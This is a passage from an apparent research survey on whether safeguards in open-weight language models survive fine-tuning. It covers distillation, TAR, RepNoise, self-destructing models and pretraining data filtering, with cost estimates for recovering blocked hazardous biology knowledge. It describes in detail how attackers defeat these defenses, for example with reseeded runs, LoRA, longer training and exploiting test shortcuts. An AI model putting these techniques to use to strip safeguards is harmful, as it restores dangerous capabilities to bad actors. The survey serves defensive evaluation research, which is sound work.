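total cost = cost per query × number of queries + cost of training

Under that proposal, the owner can set a high price per query. Someone with a complete set of open weights pays only for the computing, sees all the probabilities, and faces no usage limits. However, Libon and colleagues note that good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers.

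Some companies alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training other models. One published method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the model picks each token. Someone who holds the weights runs that step on their own machine, so they can leave the change out. The protection is unreliable even for closed models. When Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the altered answers before training a student model on them, the student became significantly more accurate. Kang and colleagues exclude this kind of copying from their tests because "no weight-level defense can withstand it in principle".

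A student model can learn only what appears in its teacher's answers, so if the developer has really removed the teacher's knowledge of nerve agents, the student will not acquire it. The student still has much of the teacher's general ability, without its resistance to training. The attacker can therefore fine-tune it in the ordinary way, but has to supply the missing knowledge.

The cost of distillation depends on whether an attacker will accept a student that is smaller, narrower, or already pretrained. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a comparable model costs as much as pretraining one, to within an order of magnitude. Libon and colleagues describe students that do well on mathematics and coding tests for a fraction of the teacher's training cost. The student in their experiments was Llama-3.2-3B, a finished open-weight model, and an attacker who starts there combines the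 first route with the second.

### An example with invented prices

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a model, filters out everything about one banned compound, and adds a lock that makes fine-tuning 100 times as expensive. An attacker wants help making the compound. Suitable training material does not exist in one place, so the attacker has to pay chemists $300,000 to write it, whichever route they take. Fine-tuning on this material would normally cost $15,000, but the lock raises that to $1.5 million.

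To copy the model instead, the attacker would spend $200,000 on prompts, $400,000 on generating 20 million answers at two cents each, and $2 million on training a student model. The total is $2.6 million, not including the cost of teaching the student the missing chemistry. Another company's open-weight model lacks these safeguards but is less capable, so it would need $100,000 worth of fine-tuning. A new model that is good only at chemistry would cost $5 million.

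| Route | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the locked model | $300,000 + $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Copy the locked model, then fine-tune the copy | $2,600,000 + $300,000 + $15,000 | $2,915,000 |
| Fine-tune the other company's model | $300,000 + $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Train a narrow model from scratch | $5,000,000 + $300,000 | $5,300,000 |

Recovery costs the attacker $400,000. With filtering and no lock, it would have cost $315,000, so a lock that multiplies the cost of fine-tuning by 100 adds only $85,000. Most of the $400,000 goes to the chemists, whose cost the lock does not affect.

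If the other company's model did not exist, the lock would be worth much more, because the cheapest remaining route costs $1.8 million. If the developer then tried a lock that multiplies the cost of fine-tuning by 1,000, fine-tuning the locked model would cost $15.3 million, but the attacker would copy it for $2.9 million instead. Strengthening the lock further would not raise the attacker's cost.

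### What the argument leaves open

The argument sets a ceiling on the cost of recovery, but it neither sets a minimum nor shows that recovery is cheap. A developer therefore cannot tell from it how far below the ceiling a particular safeguard lies. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that the absence of all harmful information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow retraining, because the speed of training also depends on how the weights are arranged.

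The first premise, that known methods can teach the capability, is most likely to hold when some model already has it. It fails for a random password, and it is only a reasonable guess for a skill that no model has yet shown. Even when a method exists, others may be unable to use it, because developers who publish weights often keep their training procedures private.

The second premise, about data, seems the weakest. Data is easy to find for subjects covered in textbooks and journals, and some skills need hardly any text because a program can check the model's attempts automatically, for example by testing whether a piece of attack software works. Other subjects need experts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered models, cites a cost of more than $200,000 for WMDP, a collection of datasets and tests that researchers use to measure dangerous knowledge. That would be expensive for two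 people with a rented machine, but a government could easily afford it.

Training data can also be secret. Suppose a drug company trains a model on thousands of its own unpublished toxicity experiments, tries to suppress what the model learned about poisons, and then publishes the weights. An outsider who wanted to train an equivalent model from scratch would have to steal the records or repeat the experiments. The cost of rebuilding could be enormous, so the retraining argument puts almost no useful limit on how strong the safeguard could be. But the published weights may now be the easiest source of the secret, and its protection depends on how well the company suppressed it. The company would have done better to leave those experiments out of the training data. Once any available model gives good answers on the subject, an outsider can train on those answers instead of the secret data.

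The third premise, that the attacker can pay, is false for most people if they would have to pretrain a large model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) assumes that this cost will continue to exclude most attackers, and suggests that controlling access to computing power would be a better way to deal with the rest. The premise holds for more attackers as the cost of rebuilding falls.

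No safeguard can stop an attacker with an unlimited budget from gaining a capability that can be learned from obtainable data. Whether a safeguard stops attackers with less money depends on what the cheaper ways of gaining the capability cost, and researchers began designing safeguards to raise that cost.

### Making an attacker prefer to start again

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed task blocking, which aims to make fine-tuning for a harmful task so costly that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". The cost of training a new model limits how much protection this can give, so task blocking tries to raise the cost of fine-tuning to that level.

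They distinguished two ways in which a pretrained model helps an attacker. When data is scarce, the model can learn a new task from few examples. When data is plentiful, even a model with random weights might learn the task, and the pretrained model only saves computing. Henderson and colleagues studied the first kind of help. In words, their measure is

head start = best result from the published model − best result from random weights

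where both models get the same number of examples and the same amount of tuning. The ideal is a head start of zero or less. A negative value gives no extra protection, though, since the attacker can replace the published weights with random ones.

Henderson and colleagues used short professional biographies in their experiment. They wanted a model that stayed good at recognizing a person's profession but was hard to train to identify the person's gender. At first the gender task was too easy. A model with random weights reached over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no head start that blocking could remove. They therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

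Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, includes a rehearsal of the attack in the developer's own training:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the gender task for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy identifies gender.
3. Change the original weights so that such copies do worse, while keeping the original good at professions.

They ran 50,000 rounds of this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Then they attacked the result with 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate (the η in the update rule), the number of steps and other settings. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of data. They let the attacker choose the settings using the full evaluation set, which favored the attacker.

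After fine-tuning, the blocked model identified gender about as poorly as a model that had started from random weights, at every dataset size tested. An older method that removes information from a model without rehearsing the attack had no visible effect. Rehearsing 16 steps of an attack was enough, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. The blocked model also learned the profession task from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, although it had already been trained on that task during the blocking.

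This is a good result on the measure they chose, but that measure covers only one of the three routes. An attacker could instead download the ordinary BERT-tiny, which still has its head start. Henderson and colleagues recognized the general problem when they discussed restricted access, noting that malicious users can turn to an equally capable open model. They also acknowledged that an attacker might reset some of the layers to escape the block, but replied that this would throw away part of the expensive pretraining. They did not measure how much computing this would take. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it.

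### What a successful defense would have to satisfy

By 2024 several groups had proposed defenses against harmful fine-tuning, with no agreement about what would count as success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* set out four conditions:

- Resistance: training on harmful data does not push the model's harmfulness above a threshold φ, which the developer chooses.
- Stability: the model remains about as good at harmless tasks as it was before.
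- Generalization: the defense also works against harmful data that the developer did not have.
- Trainability: users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes at roughly the usual speed.

The last condition is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune would still resist attackers. The paper recommends it anyway, partly because without it honest users would have a reason to break the defense.

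Resistance comes in two strengths. If M(t) is the model after t steps of harmful training, then

strong resistance: harmfulness of M(t) ≤ φ for every t

weak resistance: harmfulness of M(t) ≤ φ for every t up to some limit T

The definition of strong resistance allows unlimited training steps, and the paper also lets an attacker with the weights change the model's architecture and training method. Such an attacker could reset all the weights to random numbers and retrain the model, so strong resistance is impossible against an attacker who satisfies the three premises of the retraining argument. The paper avoids this conflict by assuming that the attacker can't afford to train a large model from scratch.

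Weak resistance is about cost, since the developer aims to make T too large for the attacker's budget. But the number of steps is a poor measure of cost. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and adds that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little.

A small demonstration in the immunization paper shows that a short test can mislead. The defense consisted of training Llama-2-7b-chat to favor refusals and assign low probability to harmful answers. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. After 75 steps of harmful training, the defended model scored 1.22, the same as the original model. But it scored that low because its answers had become useless strings of words such as "a the the whole of your own". The defended model could no longer learn a harmless task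 either, and higher learning rates still produced harmful behavior. The paper concludes that the demonstration establishes neither strong nor weak resistance. It recommends that developers test a wide range of learning rates, use as much data as they can, and design attacks with full knowledge of the defense.

Casper and colleagues claimed in 2026 that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which is the retraining argument in its shortest form. They gave no proof, and the claim depends on the same premises that the skills can be learned and the data obtained. Undoing refusal training evidently takes very little fine-tuning and data, since they report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. But teaching a model a capability that depends on secret experiments could take more data than any attacker can get.

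## Attackers who choose their own training procedure, 2024 to 2026

A developer has to finish a safeguard before publishing the weights. An attacker can then download them, read any paper that describes the safeguard, and decide how to train. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tested published defenses as such an attacker would. Most of the defenses did much worse than their designers had reported.

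### The attacker moves second

Let cost(θ, a) be what an attacker spends to recover the capability by applying procedure a to the weights θ. The designer imagines a set A of procedures and looks for weights that make even the cheapest of them expensive:

max over θ of [ min over a in A of cost(θ, a) ]

This is a max-min problem. The designer considers only weights that remain useful for ordinary work, since a file of random numbers would also resist attack. Call the solution θ*. The attacker can choose from a larger set B, which contains A and every other procedure within reach, so

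min over a in B of cost(θ*, a) ≤ min over a in A of cost(θ*, a)

The left side is the actual effort recovery takes, and the right side is the effort the designer measured. A high value on the right gives no lower bound on the left, because a single low-effort procedure outside A can lower it.

Optimizing against A can even lead the designer to the worse safeguard. Suppose two safeguards would cost an attacker these invented amounts:

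| | Procedure 1 | Procedure 2 | Procedure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard X | $90,000 | $80,000 | $500 |
| Safeguard Y | $30,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |

A designer who knows only procedures 1 and 2 calculates that an attack would cost $80,000 on X and $25,000 on Y, and so publishes X. The attacker uses procedure 3 and pays $500, whereas attacking Y would have cost $20,000. More tests with procedures 1 and 2 would only have made the designer more confident in X. Parity functions are an extreme case, since gradient methods fail to learn them but school algebra solves them immediately.

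The designer can keep adding procedures to A until release. The attacker can see roughly where the designer stopped, and can also use methods invented later.

### TAR and its revised claim

Henderson and colleagues had rehearsed attacks on a very small model. In 2024 *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which applies the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. To block a dangerous subject, TAR works as follows:

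1. Disrupt the model's knowledge of the subject with an unlearning method.
2. Fine-tune temporary copies on the subject for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. Change the original weights so that such copies end up guessing, with a penalty for losing other knowledge.

The designers repeated the second and third steps 750 times. Their formula averages over a sample of simulated attacks instead of taking the worst one, so its requirement is somewhat weaker than that of the max-min problem.

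TAR's designers tested it with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 70.5%. After fine-tuning attacks, models with earlier safeguards scored more than 60% on average, and the TAR model scored 35.2%. TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by about 11 percentage points. The designers used up to 28 attacks, some 5,000 steps long, and claimed in an early version of the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

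The 2025 published version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* has "hundreds" in the same sentence. The early abstract also called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", while the published one says progress is possible.

Meanwhile, a group from Princeton and Google had tested TAR and another defense, RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal signals for harmful material into random noise. The group included Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models in 2022. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly used the kinds of attack that each defense was claimed to withstand, and found that modest changes to the tests reversed the results.

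Some attacks succeeded when they were simply repeated with different random choices. TAR's designers had reported that two of their attacks recovered nothing and that a third brought the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three five times with the original code, varying the random choices. The reported figures were within the range they saw, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%. RepNoise's original test involved no randomness because the code always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most successful of five runs often made the model about as harmful as one with no defense.

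The testers also found that the models had retained much of the blocked knowledge. An early TAR model scored at chance when the testers looked only at which answer letter it favored. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45% without any further training. A later TAR model did not have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology. Both TAR and RepNoise models regained much of the blocked ability after fine-tuning on harmless material, which could hardly have taught them that ability.

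TAR still made some attacks harder. Qi and colleagues suspected that it did so by making the first few training steps unstable, and they found that steadier training got past the defense. TAR's designers had noticed a similar problem with the formula they inherited from Henderson's method. That formula made an attacker's loss rise sharply at the start of the attack and then fall again, so they had changed it.

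The way the designers summarized their tests also made TAR look stronger. They reported the average over all 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, and those two largely broke the safeguard, as the designers' own results showed. With invented scores of 27% for 26 attacks and 65% for the other two, the average would be

(26 × 27% + 2 × 65%) ÷ 28 ≈ 30%

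which looks close to guessing. An attacker would use one of the two that work and get 65%.

Qi and colleagues don't object to limited claims if the developer states the limits. They mention the TL-15 rating for burglary-resistant safes, which certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a specified set of common tools. Rating a model's resistance to fine-tuning in a similar way would be more honest than making a general claim of durability. The rating would probably be less useful than it is for safes, because a guard may arrive while a burglar is still working, but nobody interrupts a person training a downloaded model at home.

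### Training for longer

Qi and colleagues varied many details of the attacks. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only the length. They reviewed fifteen defenses and found that their training formulas followed four templates, each with its own limited picture of the attacker:

| Template | What the designer trains for | Where the protection may end | Defenses tested |
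|---|---|---|---|
| Stable region | The model stays safe after any change up to a fixed size | Larger changes | 3 |
| Information removal | Internal signals for harmful material carry no useful information | Training that builds new signals | 0 |
| Look-ahead | A short simulated attack fails | Longer or different attacks | 2 |
| Coupling trap | Progress on harmful material damages general ability | Weights at which the two no longer conflict | 1 |

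TAR uses the look-ahead template and RepNoise uses information removal.

The stable region shows most clearly why length matters. Suppose a model stays safe after any change to its weights of total size 1 or less, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.001. If the steps all go in roughly the same direction, the protection covers about

1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 steps

and a designer who manages to double the size of the region gains only another 1,000. Training for twice as long is usually a small expense for an attacker who has already collected the data and set up the machine. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier advice from research on attacks against image classifiers, that there are few realistic cases in which an attacker can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.

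This argument establishes that each kind of protection works only within some region, but not how large that region is. If leaving it took as much compute as pretraining, a developer would need no stronger protection. Zloczower and colleagues therefore applied six of the defenses to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack went through the same set of harmful examples three times. A scoring program rated the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

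In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. Harmfulness usually began to rise about as early as in undefended models. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest speed, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

The count of 72 includes a run in which the score rose by only 0.022, so it is slightly less impressive than it sounds. One defense, VAA, kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 at every speed. It belongs to the stable-region group and gives extra weight to the safety examples on which the model is doing worst. But this version of Zephyr was already much weaker at release, scoring 42.5% on a test of general ability against 66.4% for the ordinary version. On Qwen3-8B, VAA did not prevent harmful answers, though at the fastest speed the attack also cut general ability from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would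 not satisfy an attacker who wants a competent assistant.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, used a single dataset, and tested no information-removal defenses. The attacks made only three passes through the data, so the experiments don't show whether VAA would have held on Zephyr under a longer attack. Within those limits, their finding is useful because the attacker did not have to understand the defense or invent anything.

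### Searching for the worst case

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, took the opposite approach and searched for the most damaging attack on each model. They ran nine types of attack on 21 open-weight models, with 40 variations of each. They kept the variation that made the model most harmful, provided the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the scoring program rated some attacked models as very harmful even though they had lost so much ability that their answers might have been of little practical use.

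All 21 models scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under the strongest attack found against each. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by the defenses' designers, so poor reimplementation can't explain the failures. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Zloczower and colleagues, who used different test questions and did not search for the strongest attack.

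The worst-case score is the right measure of whether a safeguard can stop a persistent attacker, but it doesn't measure how much work the attack took. A defense that fails only on the 300th attempt has still forced the attacker through 299 failed ones. Each attempt took little compute on the 21 models, which had at most 8 billion weights. A similar search on a model with a trillion weights would take far more, though an attacker might do most of the searching on a smaller model with the same safeguard.

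These tests all use models that developers trained to refuse, and Hossain and colleagues did not focus on models that never learned the dangerous material. Most of the attacks also change the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning gives an incomplete picture, since people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

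### Models that destroy themselves

Henderson and colleagues used the term "self-destructing models" for models that give an attacker no head start. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) later took the name more literally in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, which describes SEAM, a method that makes fine-tuning on harmful material wreck the model's general ability.

SEAM uses the gradients that guide training. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_o the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's step changes the weights by −η × g_h, and for a small step this changes the ordinary loss by about

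−η × (g_h · g_o)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and the ordinary loss falls too. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions. The sum is then negative, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also pushes the model further away from harmful answers before release, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way.

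In the designers' experiments on Llama-2-7B, the defended model averaged 50.8% on four general tests before any attack, compared with 51.6% for the original. Users could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. Weak attacks did not make it harmful. The strongest brought its general score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests, and its answers no longer contained useful information. Wang and colleagues call this a "no-win situation" for the attacker and report that the destroyed model is extremely hard to restore.

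An attacker who holds the weights can copy them before training. If the model self-destructs, the attacker can delete the wrecked version and try something else, so the difficulty of restoring it would matter only to someone without another copy. The attacker loses one training run, the same as when a model keeps refusing. If one procedure in 50 works and each attempt costs $40, an attacker who tries procedures at random will spend about $2,000 on average, whether the failures produce gibberish or refusals.

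Self-destruction deters attackers more when a company sells fine-tuning on a closed model, because the customer pays for every attempt and the company can notice repeated ones. With published weights, the protection depends entirely on there being no affordable way to get the harmful ability without the general decline.

Some evidence supports that claim. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into harmless ones, which might have preserved the model's general ability, the harmfulness score reached 9.5% with SEAM, against 76.6% for the ordinary model. That is just below the 10% at which they would have counted the model as compromised. SEAM also held up in several other tests that they designed with the defense in mind. But they left to future research the attacks that best fit an actual attacker's aim, which pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.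 Neither Zloczower's group nor Hossain's tested SEAM, but Zloczower's group did test two other self-destructive defenses. With one of them, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

### Two precedents for repeated failure

These tests broke particular defenses, and the failure of even all fifteen would not prove that every possible method fails. The field is young, and most of its experiments use small models. Qi and colleagues say that improved versions of these defenses may last longer, and that existing ones may make attacks harder in some cases. They add that a safeguard could be worth having even if it only kept honest users from removing refusals by accident.

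The history of obfuscation supports the designer's optimism. The 2021 construction followed years of broken candidates, so those breaks had not shown that the goal was impossible.

Qi and colleagues point to the less encouraging history of defenses that protect image classifiers against small, deliberate changes to a picture. Researchers have published such defenses since at least 2017, and others have broken many of them with slight adjustments to the attack. This was still happening in 2025.

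So far, tamper resistance looks more like the second case. The cryptographers had an exact definition of success and could prove that any efficient attack would also solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for years. TAR, RepNoise and SEAM come with no such proof, only lists of attacks that failed. Tests of existing defenses also can't settle what future ones will achieve, but a mathematical result such as the February 2026 theorem on convergence rates can apply to defenses not yet built.

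## Models that never learned the material, 2025 to 2026

Most of the defenses that failed in those tests were added to models that already had the ability the defenses were meant to block, so an attacker only had to restore it. If the subject was filtered out of the pretraining data, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes more computing than undoing a refusal and requires data on that subject.

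### A filtered model under attack

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and saw 550 billion tokens. One model trained on everything, and the others trained on data from which the team had tried to remove hazardous biology. The filter could work in two stages:

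1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight through.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. When they used the classifier, running it took an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on one version of the biology test.

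The team then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents, which gave the simulated attacker plenty of the material the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted this attack, which ran for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. That quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals for harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. This is fairly good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

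The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model the team tested withstood the summaries combined with fine-tuning.

The team points out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable when the answer is in one paragraph, but less convincing when a novice needs a model to explain and combine 50 technical papers.

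Filtering also seems to work better for withholding facts than for preventing harmful behavior. Models that other researchers had trained on less toxic data were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. The team suggests this is because answering a technical question requires precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, while being abusive requires no particular knowledge.

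### How far below the ceiling

The ceiling on recovery cost is the cost of rebuilding the model. A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is 6 × weights × tokens. The number of weights is the same in pretraining and in the attack, so the comparison comes down to tokens:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.05%

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the compute used to pretrain the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a run costs about $50 if the attacker already has the data. At the same price per unit of compute, pretraining the model would cost about $90,000.

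It is not entirely clear whether $50 is enough to recover all the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as sufficient, while *Deep Ignorance* describes the models as still substantially resistant up to that point. If the models were still resistant then, full recovery by this method would cost more than $50. But doubling the length of the attack would add only another $50, so the computing is cheap either way.

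Good fine-tuning data could cost far more. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting it might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. If so, nearly all of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting the data, and it would disappear once someone posted a suitable dataset online.

In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further attempts to train it. This claim was too strong, because training on the right documents gives a model such a basis, and the experiment shows only that the filtered model learned slowly from them.

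### Above 60% in 126 steps

In February 2026 another group reported a much faster attack on the strictly filtered model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, raised its score on the biology test from 40.8% to 61.8% in about 126 steps. The two attacks differed in nearly every respect:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
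| Training data | Documents on the subject | 1,020 of the test's own questions |
| Examples per step | 16 long passages | 6 questions |
| Length | About 10,000 steps | Up to 510 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Test | Versions designed to limit guessing | 255 questions kept out of training |
| When the attack ended | After two passes through the data | When accuracy passed 60%, the model broke down, or the steps ran out |

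The model saw about 750 questions in 126 steps of six questions each, less than one pass through the training set. It had not seen the 255 test questions, so it could not simply have memorized their answers. But 750 short questions are unlikely to have replaced everything the filter had removed. *Deep Ignorance* had stopped training its unfiltered model soon after that model passed 50% on the standard test, so the attacked model scored higher than a model that had read the removed documents.

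More likely, the model learned how to do well on this kind of test. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the standard questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. For its main multiple-choice test, *Deep Ignorance* dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 of nearly 1,300.

The team saw something similar when it trained models on deliberately false documents about biology. The models could not have learned correct answers from these documents, yet the training often raised the scores of filtered models. The team suspected that text about biology, even when false, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

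The 126-step result is therefore weak evidence that the missing knowledge came back. The learning rate can matter a lot. At 0.00001, a third of the rate that succeeded in 126 steps, the model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

Even in this test, the filtered model took longer to pass 60% at the higher rate than models protected by any of the nine other existing defenses, which took at most about 66 steps. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering. The other defenses were applied to versions of Llama, a more capable model, and Rosati and colleagues did not include the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model in the table, so some of the delay may come from a weaker model learning more slowly.

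### Protein models of five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by training filtered and unfiltered models of the same design at each size. They used protein language models, which learn to fill in missing letters in the strings that represent proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5% of the data.

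Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, the removed subject, more in the larger models, and had little effect on other proteins. The reduction grew with model size mainly because unfiltered models improve quickly on viral proteins as they get larger. On one test, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest, while a filtered model's rose by 0.071.

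Fine-tuning on viral proteins then restored the lost performance at every size. These are the costs of matching the unfiltered model at filling in missing letters, for a group of proteins that was slow to recover:

| Weights | Computing, in billions of billions of operations | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
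| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The prices assume $4 an hour for one Nvidia H100 processor. The ranges reflect how often the team tested the models during the attack, so they leave out other uncertainty, such as how results would vary across pretraining runs with different random choices.

When the team trained the 3-billion-weight models further on a mixture of tasks, the recovered model performed almost as well as the one that had never been filtered. In the 650-million-weight model, the size for which the team reports side effects, recovery made performance on other proteins slightly worse, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins.

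An attacker might do better still, since the team tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the weights. The prices also leave out the cost of finding data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

### What happens as models grow

Recovery may have taken more computing at larger sizes because each token takes more computing in a larger model, because a larger model needs more tokens, or both. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, the computing rose at least ninefold while the model grew only a little more than fourfold, so the larger model must have needed more tokens.

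The last step up, from 650 million to 3 billion weights, is less clear. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token. Dividing its recovery compute by 4.1 gives a range of 3.4 to 5.9, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for the smaller model, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens.

There is similar evidence that filtering has a larger effect on larger language models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine while still teaching them biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show those abilities. They dropped individual words and word fragments from the training data rather than whole documents, which did less damage to biology for the same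 loss of medical ability.

At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. When whole documents were filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30. These fractions measure how little a model knows at release, and an attacker would not need 7,000 times as much computing to teach it the missing material. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford found their filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

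The two studies disagree about how recovery scales with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover, which they note contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford. Experimental design may explain some of the difference. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, as developers usually do, while Maiwald and colleagues gave all their protein models the same amount. When pretraining data grows with model size, the fraction needed for recovery can fall even if the number of tokens needed rises.

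This matters a good deal for a language model with a trillion weights. If such a model needed the same 300 million tokens as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the price of the attack would rise only with the number of weights:

$50 × (1,000 billion ÷ 6.9 billion) ≈ $7,000

If the model instead needed the same fraction of its pretraining tokens, and the developer had used 30 trillion, the attack would take about 16 billion tokens and cost roughly $400,000. There may not be that much text on the subject, although an attacker could train on a smaller collection many times. Both figures are rough estimates, and many of the largest models would cost less to train because they use only some of their weights for each token.

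The lower figure seems more plausible for factual knowledge, because the number of facts in a subject doesn't depend on the size of the model or how much other material it was trained on. If that is right, recovery costs more dollars as models grow, but a smaller share of the cost of rebuilding. The $7,000 attack would use 0.001% of the pretraining tokens, compared with 0.05% in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues say the rising cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It might be one for two programmers with $5,000, but on these numbers a funded group could easily pay for the computing.

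### Whether a model can work out what is missing

All these estimates assume that the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. A capable model might infer some of it from what remains, or learn it from fragments that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from short phrases inside English documents. A filter that judges whole documents would probably keep most such phrases.

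In practice, filtering leaves much of the harmful knowledge in the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic that filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. If that means the model's margin above guessing shrank by a third, two-thirds of it remained.

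The protein models inferred some of the missing material. The filtered model that improved by 0.071 had seen related proteins from other sources but no viral ones, and its improvement was still about 36% of the unfiltered model's. Further training on non-viral data alone, which the filter would have allowed, closed between a third and two-thirds of the original gap, depending on the test. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Scale AI, working with Princeton and others, also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models, and that common techniques can recover it.

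Other results suggest limits on how much a model can infer about material it never saw. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families, which implies that the models had relied on direct examples of each one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, although their training data included plenty of biology. But with at most 1.8 billion weights, they were probably too weak to reason from biology to medicine.

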